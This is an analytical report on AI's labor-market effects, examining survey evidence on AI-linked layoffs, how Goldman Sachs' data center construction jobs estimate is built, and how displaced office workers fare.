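The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how using AI had affected "this business's total employment" over the previous six months. In the latest round, from November 2025 to February 2026, 2.0% said AI had decreased it, 2.3% said AI had increased it, and 95.7% reported no change, according to Tabarrok. Two years earlier, slightly more businesses had reported a change in either direction. Among businesses using AI, 10% said it performed a task that an employee used to do, while 44% said it supplemented or enhanced an employee's work. Among firms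 where AI had taken over tasks, the share saying it had taken over a large number of them rose from 2.4% to 7.1% between the two rounds. AI can evidently take over tasks without the company cutting jobs, at least at first.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York measures layoffs more directly, through a survey each August that asks firms in New York and northern New Jersey that use AI whether they are changing their workforces as a result. The bank's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports that in 2026, 4% of the service firms that used AI had laid off workers because of it in the previous six months, up from 1% a year earlier. Another 15% had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have, 13% had hired more, and over a third had retrained staff. No manufacturer reported such layoffs. Since 61% of service firms used AI, roughly one in forty of all service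 firms in the region had laid off workers because of it.

Fewer firms seem to have laid people off because of AI than had expected to. In the 2025 round, 13% of service firms anticipated AI layoffs within six months, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Leads to Retraining, not Replacing, Workers* (2025). That is well above the 4% in the 2026 survey, though the comparison isn't an exact test of the forecast because the 4% covers a later six-month period.

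Executives in other countries also expect more change than they have seen. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment at their firm over the past three years. On average, the executives predicted that it would cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. If companies act on such predictions before the technology is ready, some of the resulting layoffs will belong to the group where AI was expected to do the work but was not yet doing it.

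Goldman also has secondhand survey evidence from October 2025, when it asked more than 100 of its investment bankers about their clients. The bankers reported that 11% of clients were cutting staff because of AI, or 31% in technology, media and communications, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. While 47% of the bankers said their clients used AI mainly to raise productivity and revenue, only a fifth said their clients used it mostly to cut costs. Briggs told Axios in *AI is not to blame for labor market woes (yet)* that there was a "clear skew" toward productivity and revenue. An investment bank's clients are mostly large companies, which may be why the 11% is so much higher than the Census figure. The bankers may also have repeated what their clients tell investors, in which case any AI washing would also affect the survey results.

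Another 11% figure comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. In 2026 the OECD surveyed more than 8,000 employers in 11 countries, including the United States, and more than 22,000 workers in 13. According to preliminary results reported in the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* (2026), 11% of employers that used AI had reduced their staff over the past year, and 39% had increased it. The reductions were for any reason, not just because of AI, and employers that used AI were no more likely to have made them than those that did not, at 12%.

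The OECD separately asked employers whose staff numbers had changed what part AI had played. Few said it had played a major role in reductions, according to the OECD's *The employment impact of AI*. Among those that did link their cuts to AI, 38% had only paused hiring, 28% had only laid people off and 31% had done both, Kommersant reports. Even a complete count of layoffs would therefore miss the 38% that only paused hiring. Of the workers surveyed, 8% knew of AI-related cuts at their own employer, and 16% seriously feared losing their job to AI within a year.

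### How large the errors could be

The 208,000 figure is a roughly accurate count of the job cuts that employers have publicly blamed on AI. It is probably higher than the number of jobs that AI already does, because it includes cuts made in the expectation that AI will improve, cuts made to pay for AI investment, and cuts made for other reasons but blamed on AI ("AI washing"). But it is probably lower than the total number of jobs that employers have eliminated or left unfilled because of AI.

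There are specific reasons to doubt that AI caused some of the 208,000 layoffs. Amazon's cuts of October 2025 and Block's of February 2026 account for about 18,000 if Challenger filed them all under AI. About 15,000 more probably come from cuts where the employer only hinted at AI, which would explain why Goldman's total is higher than Challenger's. Together these make 33,000, or 16% of the total, though AI may well have played a part in some of them. No one has published a breakdown of what the employers meant in the remaining 175,000 cases. If a quarter of those were AI washing, the total would fall by another 44,000, but the evidence doesn't favor a quarter over a tenth or a half.

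The understatement has no such limit. The job cuts that employers announced in 2025 equal about 6% of the roughly 20 million layoffs and discharges in an ordinary year. Most of the rest happen at employers too small to attract attention, or a few people at a time. If AI caused 1% of the unannounced layoffs, that would be about 190,000 a year, nearly as many as Goldman has counted since May 2023. The true share could be far below 1%.

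Jobs that firms left unfilled because of AI could add to the losses. In the New York Fed's survey, nearly four service firms hired fewer people because of AI for every one that laid people off. If that ratio held nationally, and if each firm's decision affected the same number of workers, AI would have prevented about 780,000 hires on top of the 208,000 layoffs. On the same assumptions, firms that hired more people because of AI would have added about 680,000 jobs. The net loss would then be around 310,000 jobs, about 50% more than Goldman's count. Both assumptions are crude, and a small change in either hiring figure would change the result a lot. If 17% of firms had hired more people because of AI instead of 13%, the net loss would shrink to about 100,000.

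## How the construction figure is estimated

The figure of 319,000 data center construction jobs is an estimate, because no official source counts these workers separately. The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys about 119,000 businesses and government agencies each month and assigns each workplace to an industry by its main activity, according to its report *The Employment Situation* (2026). An electrical contractor is therefore classified in the same branch of construction whether its employees wire data centers, hospitals or shopping malls.

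Goldman's figure is the number of jobs in the branches of construction that do data center work, beyond what the general construction trend would predict. The economists attribute this excess to data centers. If electrical contractors had grown so fast because of hospital construction, the 319,000 would include jobs building hospitals too. The estimate also misses people who work on data centers for employers in other industries, such as temporary staffing agencies, engineering firms and switchgear factories. BLS payroll figures leave out most self-employed tradespeople.

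### Which branches and which trend

In June 2026 Lichtenberg described the jobs as those of electrical contractors, specialists in heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC), and workers in utility and commercial building construction. Data centers need HVAC contractors because their computers give off a lot of heat. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026), a public article from March, mentions HVAC contractors, electrical contractors and "other workers to build data centers". Neither account gives a complete list.

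The public accounts also omit which month of 2022 Goldman starts from, whether it counts electricians who work on houses, and how it draws the trend. The trend could be the growth of all construction employment, the growth of the branches that do no data center work, or a line fitted through earlier years. Goldman's clients may know more, but an outsider can't reproduce the 319,000 figure.

The simplest calculation that fits Goldman's description, a gain relative to the broader construction trend, is:

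excess = employment now − (employment in 2022 × growth of construction as a whole)

The estimate depends on how fast construction as a whole grew. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the exposed branches had 3.0 million jobs in 2022 and have 3.4 million now. If construction as a whole grew by 5% over that period, the exposed branches would have reached 3.15 million jobs at the same rate, and the estimate is the excess, 250,000. If it grew by 7%, they would have reached 3.21 million, and the estimate falls by 60,000 to 190,000, even though the exposed branches have the same number of jobs.

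The excess is so sensitive because it is a fairly small difference between two large numbers. It can rise in a month when no data center contractor hires anyone, if employment falls elsewhere in construction and pulls the trend down.

The estimate also depends on whether "construction as a whole" includes the exposed branches. If it does, a data center boom raises the trend that Goldman compares it with, which lowers the estimate. In the same invented example, suppose construction as a whole grew by 5%, from 7.5 million jobs in 2022 to 7.875 million. The branches without data center work then went from 4.5 million jobs to 4.475 million, a fall of about 0.6%. Measured against those branches alone, the excess is about 417,000 jobs instead of 250,000. In general, the excess over the whole equals the excess over the rest multiplied by the rest's share of construction jobs in the starting year,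 which is 60% in this example.

### A rough reconstruction

Bureau of Labor Statistics data allow a partial check of the estimate. According to the Bureau's *Employment for Construction*, building equipment contractors, which include electrical, plumbing and HVAC firms, had 2,586,500 jobs in 2022 and 2,793,000 in 2025, a gain of 206,500, or 8.0%. These figures include the self-employed. Employment in all specialty trades, from roofing to plastering, grew by 3.7% over the same three years. At that rate, equipment contractors would have had about 2,682,000 jobs in 2025, about 111,000 fewer than they actually had.

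Utility system construction covers power lines, pipelines and similar work. Employment there grew by 10.4%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which reports it as an index rather than a number of jobs. If the branch had about half a million jobs in 2022, its excess in 2025 was about 33,000 jobs. The combined excess of the two branches was about 144,000, while Goldman put the gain at 216,000 in March 2026. Commercial building construction could plausibly account for much of the remaining 72,000.

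If the trend is taken from all of construction instead of the specialty trades, the excess in the two branches falls by half, to about 73,000. Payroll employment in construction grew by about 6% between 2022 and October 2025, according to both the BLS figures and an older set reprinted in GuruFocus' *All Employees, Construction*. The comparison is imperfect because payroll figures leave out most of the self-employed. But commercial building construction would have to supply more than 140,000 excess jobs to reach 216,000, and all nonresidential building firms together employed only 918,300 people in October 2025. Goldman therefore probably uses a slower trend than 6%, or more branches than the press accounts name.

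The starting month makes a smaller difference. Electrical contractors had 1,005,000 employees in February 2022, 1,044,000 in December 2022 and 1,116,000 in October 2025, according to YCharts' *US Construction, Electrical Contractors Employees*, which reproduces a monthly BLS series. The raw gain is therefore 111,000 from February and 72,000 from December. But construction as a whole also grew quickly during 2022, so subtracting the trend removes much of the difference. The excess for these contractors is about 36,000 with the February start and 25,000 with the December start.

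The same series gives reason to doubt that data centers drove the hiring from the start. Electrical contractors added about 52,000 jobs in 2022, 37,000 in 2023, 23,000 in 2024 and 15,000 in 2025. Growth was fastest before the AI boom, which began with the release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and hiring slowed as the boom grew. Data centers could still have had a large effect if contractors ran out of electricians to hire, or if data center work replaced other work that was declining.

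### What else raises or lowers the excess

The BLS figures for October 2026 divide construction into five branches. They show where growth has come from, but don't separate out data center work.

| Branch | October 2025 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonresidential specialty trades | 2,847,500 | 2,948,600 | +3.6% |
| Nonresidential building | 918,300 | 952,600 | +3.7% |
| Heavy and civil engineering | 1,183,500 | 1,212,700 | +2.5% |
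| Residential specialty trades | 2,368,200 | 2,332,400 | −1.5% |
| Residential building | 925,300 | 920,900 | −0.5% |
| All construction | 8,243,000 | 8,367,000 | +1.5% |

Homebuilding lost about 40,000 jobs over the year. Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026) connects the slowdown in building houses and apartments to oversupply, which has nothing to do with AI. The slowdown still raises the excess because it lowers the trend. The three branches in the table that don't build homes gained about 165,000 jobs, and the formula counts about 90,000 of them as excess. If homebuilding employment had stayed level, total construction employment would have grown by 2.0%, and the excess would have been about 66,000. Weak homebuilding therefore accounts for roughly a quarter of the year's excess in these branches.

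Factories further complicate the attribution. In 2022, the year Goldman measures from, Congress passed two laws subsidizing the construction of chip and battery plants, which need the same electricians and HVAC crews as data centers. AI is one reason to build chip plants, since data centers use the chips, but the subsidies also had other aims, such as reducing dependence on Asian suppliers. Battery plants mostly serve the car industry and would have been built without AI.

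AI is partly responsible for the construction of new power plants and transmission lines, because data centers use a lot of electricity. Evan Tylenda, an analyst at Goldman, estimates that the United States will need to fill roughly 500,000 net new jobs by 2030 to meet growing demand for power. But utilities are also replacing old equipment and connecting new factories and homes. If Goldman counts all utility construction, its figure includes work that would have happened without AI.

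*One-Half of Metro Areas Add Construction Jobs Over the Past 12 Months* (October 2026), from the trade group Associated General Contractors of America, named data centers, power and factories together as the work driving growth. Other metro areas lost construction jobs, and the Atlanta area lost the most, even though it is one of the country's largest data center markets. Contractors there evidently cut more jobs on other kinds of work than they added on data centers.

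Data center contractors may also hire people away from other projects. If an electrician moves from a firm that wires houses to one that wires data centers, residential trades lose a job and nonresidential specialty trades gain one, so total construction employment doesn't change. The excess rises by one if Goldman counts only nonresidential firms, but stays the same if it counts all electrical contractors. It also stays the same if an electrician moves from an office tower to a data center without changing firms. The excess can therefore overstate the number of new jobs and understate the number of people building data centers.

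Contractors are probably competing for the same workers. Construction unemployment was 3.5% in September 2026, and the number of jobseekers with construction experience had fallen sharply, according to the Associated General Contractors of America's *Contractors Add 11,000 Jobs in September, Construction Unemployment Rate Drops to 3.5%* (2026). Hourly construction wages had risen by 4.3% in a year, faster than wages in the economy as a whole. With so few experienced people out of work, a contractor that needs electricians has to train new ones or hire them away from another employer. AI causes this movement of workers, but moving a job from one project to another doesn't increase the total number of jobs.

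Revisions can move the excess in either direction. BLS revises each month's payroll estimate in each of the next two months. It first estimated that construction gained 11,000 jobs in September, then raised that to 16,000 a month later. Once a year it also corrects the whole series against nearly complete employment counts from unemployment insurance tax records. The next annual correction is due in early 2027 and could change the 319,000 figure even though actual employment would be the same.

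### The rise from 212,000 to 319,000

The increase of 107,000 in six months comes to about 18,000 a month, twice the pace Goldman reported in May. Faster building, revised data or a new method could each produce such a jump.

Goldman's estimate has changed before for reasons other than hiring. Goldman put the gain since 2022 at 216,000 in mid-March and at 212,000 by the end of May. If these branches were adding 9,000 jobs a month beyond the trend, the estimate should have passed 230,000 by then. Goldman must have lowered its figures for earlier months by around 20,000, either because BLS had revised the payroll data or because Goldman's economists had changed their calculation.

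Revisions to the payroll data probably don't explain the later jump. BLS introduced its latest annual correction in early 2026, before the May tracker, and its October figures still use it. In between, BLS made only its ordinary monthly revisions, each of which affects just two months.

Hiring explains part of the rise. Measured against construction as a whole, the excess in the three branches that don't build homes grew by about 7,500 jobs a month in the year to October, and by about 10,000 a month from August to October. Six months at those rates would add 45,000 to 60,000 jobs, or about half of the 107,000. Goldman's list is probably narrower than these three branches, and the branches on it may have grown faster than the others. But the three together gained only 90,000 excess jobs in twelve months, which is less than Goldman's estimate rose in six.

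Almost all of the year's hiring would have to fall between May and October to make up the difference, but hiring picked up months before the May tracker, which should already have included that increase. Nonresidential construction added 28,800 jobs in November 2025, according to Contractor Supply Magazine's *Nonresidential Construction Adds 28,800 Jobs in November* (2025). The industry had gained 52,000 jobs since that August, after losing 9,000 in the first eight months of the year.

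The rest of the jump may come from a lower trend. Compared with homebuilding alone instead of all construction, the excess in the three other branches grew by about 225,000 over the year, or almost 19,000 a month, which is very close to Goldman's new pace. Homebuilding also lost jobs faster toward the end, about 16,000 from August to October after about 25,000 in the previous ten months. If Goldman now measures against branches without data center work, or has otherwise lowered its trend, a surge in hiring isn't needed to explain the jump. A longer list of exposed branches would also raise the total. Lichtenberg mentions no change of method, and Goldman hasn't publicly explained the rise.

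Contractors most likely kept hiring at about the spring pace or a little faster, which produced around half of the 107,000 increase. A lower trend or a change in the calculation probably produced the rest, so the increase is not a reliable count of the jobs that data centers created in six months.

### Construction spending

Construction spending is a useful check because the Census Bureau tracks it by type of project, with a separate category for data centers. *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing* (Obando, 2026) reported that spending on data centers jumped in October 2026 while spending on manufacturing plants fell. Total private spending on nonresidential construction rose by 1% from September. Because factory construction was shrinking, contractors' recent hiring is easier to attribute to data centers than their hiring in 2023.

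This is better evidence that data center work is growing than that it has created a particular number of jobs. The Census Bureau records spending in dollars without adjusting for inflation, so the total rises when electricians or transformers become more expensive. An increase in October also comes too late to explain much of the hiring in a tracker Goldman published on December 1.

Contractors describe a similar split between data centers and other construction. Ken Simonson, chief economist of the Associated General Contractors of America, told Obando that other projects were "being held back" despite the demand for data centers and power. Obando (2026) reported in *Construction’s latest economic reports reveal less confidence despite more work* that a month earlier, contractors had become less confident even though they had more work, and that they blamed high construction costs and slow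 demand outside the data center boom. Weak demand for other buildings lowers the trend just as weak homebuilding does, and some of that weakness may be an indirect effect of AI if data centers are bidding up wages and material prices.

Anirban Basu is chief economist of Associated Builders and Contractors, another trade group. In December 2025 he attributed the growth in nonresidential specialty trades "at least partially" to the need for electricians on data centers, according to Contractor Supply Magazine. His group's measure of backlog, the work that contractors have signed for but haven't yet done, had fallen over the year for every size of firm except those with more than $100 million in annual revenue. A boom in very large projects would produce that pattern, since small firms rarely win the main contract for a data center.

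### The November 2026 jobs report

BLS published its first estimates for November three days after Goldman's tracker, so the 319,000 does not include the 8,800 jobs that nonresidential specialty trade contractors added that month. Lichtenberg reports that Ariane Curtis, an economist at the research firm Capital Economics, called employment related to data center construction "the one area which continues to be a bright spot". Manufacturers of fabricated metals and of computers and electronics added a combined 6,500 jobs. Some of those workers presumably make parts for data centers, but Goldman's construction figure does not include them.

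The contrast between the contractors and the wider economy is real but easy to exaggerate. BLS considers a monthly change in total payrolls statistically significant only if it is about 122,000 or more, so November's loss of 6,000 is indistinguishable from no change. BLS also makes large revisions. In early November it raised its estimates for August and September by a combined 84,000 jobs, and a month later it made a downward revision of nearly the same size.

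Construction gained 8,000 jobs in November, according to Wolf Street. Nonresidential specialty contractors gained about 8,800, while the other branches together lost about 800. If the contractors had grown at the same rate as all construction, they would have added about 2,800 jobs, so the formula gives an excess of about 6,000 for the month. Utility and commercial building firms could add to that, but 6,000 is closer to the 9,000 a month that Goldman reported in May than to the 18,000 a month implied by its December figure.

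## How long data center construction jobs last and who can take them

A large data center can take thousands of people to build and usually needs at most a few hundred to run. Construction employment therefore stays high only while companies keep starting new projects. The work also requires skills that few laid-off office workers have.

### From site work to operation

Crews first clear and grade the land, build roads and connect the site to power and water. Other crews then pour the foundations and put up the shell, which resembles a warehouse. Next, electricians, pipefitters and cooling contractors install transformers, backup generators and chillers. Before the servers go live, technicians test all of these systems in a stage called commissioning. Construction Owners, a trade publication, describes the work of Blaine Boone, who checks that backup power takes over when the utility fails.

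Construction typically takes 18 to 24 months, according to *Data Centers*, a 2017 report by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Land and the building made up 27% of the initial cost, and the other 73% went to electrical and mechanical equipment, including installation. Most workers don't stay for the whole project. The grading crew, for example, leaves long before the electricians finish. Once the center opens, the owner needs security guards, technicians and engineers, who work in shifts around the clock.

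Meta is building its largest campus in Richland Parish, in rural northeastern Louisiana. When the state announced the project in December 2024, it expected construction to last through 2030 and employ about 5,000 workers at its peak, and it expected 500 permanent jobs. Meta has since raised the budget from $10 billion to $50 billion and plans a capacity of 5 gigawatts, according to *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The larger plan means construction will employ more people, last longer, or both.

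Oracle is developing a campus for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas. The Wall Street Journal reported early on that a facility there would take 1,500 people to build and about 100 full-time employees to run, according to eWeek's *WSJ Debunks AI Data Centers Jobs Myth*. More than 8,000 construction workers had worked on the project between 2024 and March 2026, according to Oracle (2026). That total is cumulative, so fewer people were on site at any one time. For example, 2,000 positions each held by four people in turn would add up to 8,000 workers.

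Both projects started with plans for 10 to 15 construction workers per permanent employee. Skinner (2026) likewise found in *How many jobs do data centers create?* that some centers employ fewer than 10% as many people in operation as in construction. OpenAI (2024) was far more optimistic in a document on the economics of its infrastructure, which assumed 80 employees per 100 megawatts, or 4,000 for a 5-gigawatt site. That is eight times the 500 permanent jobs that Louisiana expected from Meta's campus, although the state made its estimate before Meta enlarged the plan to 5 gigawatts.

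### Job-years

Jobs of different lengths can be added together in job-years, where one job-year is one job held for one year. A construction job that lasts two years counts as 2 job-years, and an operating job that lasts twenty years counts as 20.

The Chamber estimated that a typical data center supports 1,688 local jobs during construction and 157 a year in operation. Both figures include jobs at suppliers and at businesses where the workers spend their wages. The 1,688 is probably closer to a number of job-years than to the number of people employed at one time. The Chamber calculated it by multiplying $123.5 million of local construction spending by 13.67 jobs per million dollars. Total wages were $77.7 million, or $46,000 per job, which is plausible for a year's work in 2017. If each job had lasted two years, the pay would have been only $23,000 a year. If so, construction lasting 18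 to 24 months supports about 840 to 1,130 jobs at a time.

For Meta's original Louisiana plan, the table assumes that the workforce averages half of its 5,000 peak over six years.

| | Construction job-years | Permanent jobs | Operating job-years after 10 years | Operating job-years after 20 years | Years for operation to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber's typical center | 1,688 | 157 | 1,570 | 3,140 | 11 |
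| Meta's original Louisiana plan | 15,000 | 500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 30 |

The Chamber says owners typically write off a data center over 15 years. In that time, operating the Chamber's typical center would provide more work than building it, while operating Meta's would provide half as much work as building it. The result for Meta depends heavily on the assumption that the construction workforce averages half its peak. If it averaged 70% of the peak, operation would take 42 years to provide as much work as construction.

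Some construction work returns after a data center opens, because owners replace equipment and expand capacity. About a quarter of the data center work done by Local 26, an electricians' union branch, is modernizing and expanding existing electrical systems, according to Construction Owners. These jobs can last longer than the original building project, but they move between sites.

### The American Edge Project's estimate

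The American Edge Project estimates that data centers will create about 4.7 million temporary construction jobs and 697,000 permanent jobs. CBS News' *Data center frenzy is spurring a jobs boomlet for blue-collar workers* describes the project as a policy advocacy group that Meta formed. The group received $38 million from Meta in its 2019 and 2020 fiscal years, according to Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*. Meta is one of the largest builders of data centers, so it benefits if the public expects them to create many jobs.

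The 4.7 million jobs would come from 2,788 centers that companies had announced or started building, according to Equipment World's *Data Center Construction Boom Continues*. American Edge almost certainly applied the Chamber's 2017 figure of 1,688 construction jobs to every center, since 2,788 times 1,688 is 4,706,144. The permanent jobs come to exactly 250 per center. American Edge's figures for Arkansas match these rates. Axios' *Arkansas is a data center growth spot* (2025) gives nearly 12,000 construction jobs and 1,750 permanent jobs for seven planned centers, and multiplying 1,688 and 250 by seven gives 11,816 and 1,750.

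If so, the 4.7 million counts job-years, many of them outside construction. American Edge nevertheless presents it as a number of jobs. TECNA's *New Report*, the press release for the study, combines the temporary and permanent jobs into 5.4 million and doesn't mention job-years. If 4.7 million people worked on data centers at once, they would be equal in number to more than half of all US construction employees. Spread over ten years, 4.7 million job-years would average 470,000 jobs, including those at suppliers and local businesses.

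The estimate may assume too little work per center and too many centers. The average data center project cost $633 million in 2025, according to Guckes and Bell (2026) in *February 2026 Data Center Report*. That is almost three times the cost of the Chamber's typical center, so a new one probably takes more work to build. But Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues (2025) found that companies abandon about a third of planned projects, in *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*, a Federal Reserve working paper.

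The estimate of permanent jobs looks too high even by the industry's standards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's messaging guide, *Data Center Core Messages Responses May 2026* (2026), gives 100 to 150 permanent jobs for a large campus, which may include several data centers. At that rate, 2,788 data centers would have 279,000 to 418,000 permanent jobs, even if each were a separate campus.

### Independent and critical estimates

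Estimates of how many people work at data centers differ by a factor of 26. In a report for the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, the consultancy PwC put direct employment at 603,000 in 2023. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group critical of the industry, objects that PwC counted everyone in a broad data processing category, including people in unrelated businesses. Its *New Research Debunks Data Center Industry Job Claims* (2026) estimates that as few as 23,000 people held permanent jobs at US data centers in 2024.

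The lower number is probably too low. It would mean an average of fewer than six employees at each of the more than 4,000 active data centers. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five employees, so the average center would have barely more than one person working at a time. Many centers are small, but the large ones need far more people.

Bahar and Wright provide better evidence on local jobs, summarized in Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*. They used county employment data from 2003 through 2024 to study about 1,500 facilities and 52 projects that companies had announced and then canceled. Developers tend to choose places that are already growing, so the canceled projects provide a useful comparison. In counties that got their first large center, data processing employment rose by 56% over the first decade of operation, but that was only about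 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. Wages did not change. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, which says that donations don't influence its findings.

Virginia's sales-tax exemption for data centers cost an estimated $1.6 billion in fiscal year 2025. Food & Water Watch counted about 5,400 permanent data center jobs in the state, which would put the cost at almost $300,000 per job for that year. With three times as many jobs, it would still be nearly $100,000. This calculation leaves out construction workers and the other taxes that data centers pay, so it overstates the cost per job across all the jobs they support. It also counts every permanent job as a result of the exemption. Some centers would have been built without it, and excluding their jobs would raise the cost per job.

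The Brookings researchers found that incentives equal about 2% of construction investment in counties with hyperscale centers, which large technology companies build for their own use, and 62% in counties with colocation centers, whose owners rent space to other companies. Tax breaks may therefore matter more for colocation centers, even though those centers create fewer local jobs.

### What keeps construction employment high

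The number of data center construction jobs depends on how many centers are being built. Suppose contractors start 100 centers a year, and each needs 1,000 workers for two years. Once the first centers are finished, 200 are always under construction and employ 200,000 people. Each year, about 100,000 jobs end and another 100,000 begin. If starts fall to 50 a year, employment drops to 100,000 within two years, even though companies are still building. Employment keeps growing in this example only if contractors start more centers each year than the year before.

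Guckes and Bell put the value of data center construction starts at $77.7 billion in 2025, almost three times the 2024 figure, with $44.4 billion in the fourth quarter alone. Another $88 billion of projects were in preconstruction, enough for only about six months of starts at the fourth-quarter pace. But companies keep announcing new projects, and many expand existing campuses, as Meta has done in Louisiana. Brandsaas and colleagues project that data center investment in 2027 will be between $360 billion and $930 billion, depending on how many new plans companies make.

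Companies could cut back if AI earns less than they expect or if they can no longer finance so much building. A lack of electricity or local opposition could also hold up projects. More than 100 communities have adopted moratoriums on data centers, according to Brookings, and a bill introduced in Congress in March 2026 would pause construction of large AI data centers nationwide.

Electricians who lose data center work can still wire hospitals and factories. Data centers made up about 8% of private nonresidential construction spending in May 2026, according to *Data Centers*, from the Associated General Contractors of America. Contractors say other projects are being held back, and some of those might restart if labor became cheaper. But the end of the boom would probably bring lower pay and some unemployment, especially if other construction were also weak.

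### Whether laid-off office workers could do the work

Electricians usually train for four or five years as apprentices, earning less than fully qualified workers. Plumbers and HVAC technicians also need years of training. A marketing writer or customer service representative could start sooner as a laborer or an electrician's helper, but those jobs pay less and don't relieve the shortage of experienced workers.

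This shortage is the main labor constraint on data center projects. Oxford Economics cites reports that specialized workers can double their wages by moving to data centers. Boone, the commissioning technician, said workers come to Northern Virginia from all over the country, but "there's not enough people to do those jobs." Contractors can't quickly solve this by hiring people without experience, because apprentices need qualified workers to train them.

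In June 2026 Meta announced a $115 million program to train workers for data centers, including electricians and plumbers, according to CBS News' *Meta launches program to train workers for data center jobs*. Hale (2026) reports in *Meta wants to train Americans to build its data centers* that the course is free and takes five weeks. That is enough to prepare someone for an entry-level job but not to replace an apprenticeship. Even at $5,000 per person, the budget would cover 23,000 people, or about one for every nine layoffs in Goldman's count. The places are not reserved for people who lost jobs to AI. Meta is also working with North America's Building Trades Unions to expand the supply of skilled workers, according to Compton (2026) in *Meta taps skilled trades workers to power America’s AI infrastructure boom*.

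Pay would attract some office workers but not others. In May 2024, the median electrician earned about $62,000 a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Customer service representatives earned about $43,000, graphic designers $61,000 and software developers $133,000. A customer service representative could earn more after qualifying as an electrician, while a developer would typically lose more than half of their salary. CBS News reports that data center technicians, who maintain the servers, have a median salary of $88,000 on the job site Glassdoor. Their work is closer to what laid-off IT workers already know, but there are far fewer of these jobs than construction jobs.

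Location is another obstacle. Companies often build data centers in rural areas, while many of the technology companies that have blamed layoffs on AI are based in large cities. A worker laid off in Seattle might have to move to Texas for a job that ends in a year or two. Skilled trades workers often travel from site to site for such jobs. Greg Wright, one of the Brookings researchers, told CBS News that construction companies "ship people in" and that those workers spend money on hotels and meals.

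Traveling crews can also take jobs that local people hoped to get. Mahoney (2026), in *Meta's Data Center Will Be the Biggest in the U.S*, reports that residents of two majority-Black towns near the Louisiana campus fear that the jobs aren't reaching them. The local supply of labor varies by project. Columbus State University's *Economic and Labor Market Impacts Analysis of a Proposed Data Center Development* found that local workers could fill most of the jobs at a proposed 600-megawatt center in the Columbus area of Georgia and Alabama, but that workers in specialized trades would be scarce.

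### Goldman's study of displaced workers

Changing occupations is harder for older workers, since a 50-year-old who starts a five-year apprenticeship has fewer working years left to benefit from it. On October 29, 2026, Goldman economist Pierfrancesco Mei published a study of how people fare after losing AI-exposed jobs, with results by age. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the results.

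Mei used the Displaced Worker Supplement, a government survey that asks people every two years about jobs they lost involuntarily in the previous three years. The sample included more than 15,000 people who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. Those who lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find new work than other displaced workers. They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to still be unemployed a year later.

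Workers aged 35 and over from AI-exposed jobs took about five weeks longer than other displaced workers to return to full-time work. For those under 35, the difference was about three weeks. Younger workers also held fewer temporary jobs before returning to full-time work. Lichtenberg adds that the older workers' new jobs tend to be exposed to AI too, so some of these workers may be displaced again.

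The study defines AI-exposed jobs as those whose tasks AI might be able to do, so employers may have eliminated them for other reasons. A slump in hiring by technology companies could also lengthen these workers' searches. The survey took place in January 2026, when only people who had lost their jobs at the very start of 2025 could have been unemployed for a full year, so the estimate of unemployment after a year is less certain than the estimate of longer searches.

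*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland commentary, supports the finding about longer searches. Unemployment has risen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young people. Workers in those occupations have been taking longer to find new jobs, but they have not been leaving their jobs any faster.

The official results for all displaced workers show a larger age gap. Among people who lost jobs between 2023 and 2025 after at least three years with the employer, 72.9% of the 25-to-54-year-olds had jobs again in January 2026, but only 57.3% of the 55-to-64-year-olds did. Of the workers with similar tenure who had lost full-time jobs and found new ones, about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from 62% in the previous survey.

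An earlier Goldman study examined workers who had lost jobs to technology, using data going back to 1979. Ten years after the loss, their real earnings were 10 percentage points below those of workers who had not lost their jobs, according to KTVZ. The gap was smaller for younger, college-educated and urban workers, and for people who had retrained. Many of the office workers companies are now laying off are college-educated and live in cities, so they may lose less income than factory workers did in earlier decades.

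### Who bears the cost

Total employment can recover even if no graphic designers become electricians. A laid-off designer might take an office job at a hospital, while a school leaver who would once have studied design becomes an apprentice electrician. Over time, the workforce can change mainly through the choices of people entering it, and Mei found that college students are already shifting toward majors that lead to less AI-exposed jobs.

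But if the designer spends an extra month unemployed and then takes a pay cut, an electrician's raise in Texas doesn't make up for it. Whether laid-off workers can move into construction therefore affects who bears the cost of AI, even if total employment stays the same. Retraining can reduce that cost, but few people with a mortgage and children can afford several years on an apprentice's pay.

Workers who lose jobs to AI would probably fare worse in a recession. Goldman's earlier study found that people who lost jobs to technology during recessions spent three more weeks unemployed and were 5 percentage points more likely to lose work again. If a collapse in AI investment caused the recession, data center construction workers would be looking for jobs at the same time.

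## What other evidence says about AI and employment

Economists can estimate AI's effect on employment without asking employers for their reasons. They check whether employment has grown more slowly in jobs that AI could do than in jobs that it mostly can't. This method captures unfilled vacancies as well as layoffs. It works only if employment in both groups would have grown at about the same rate without AI, and most of the disagreement in this research is about whether it would have.

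### Elsie Peng's estimate of the net drag

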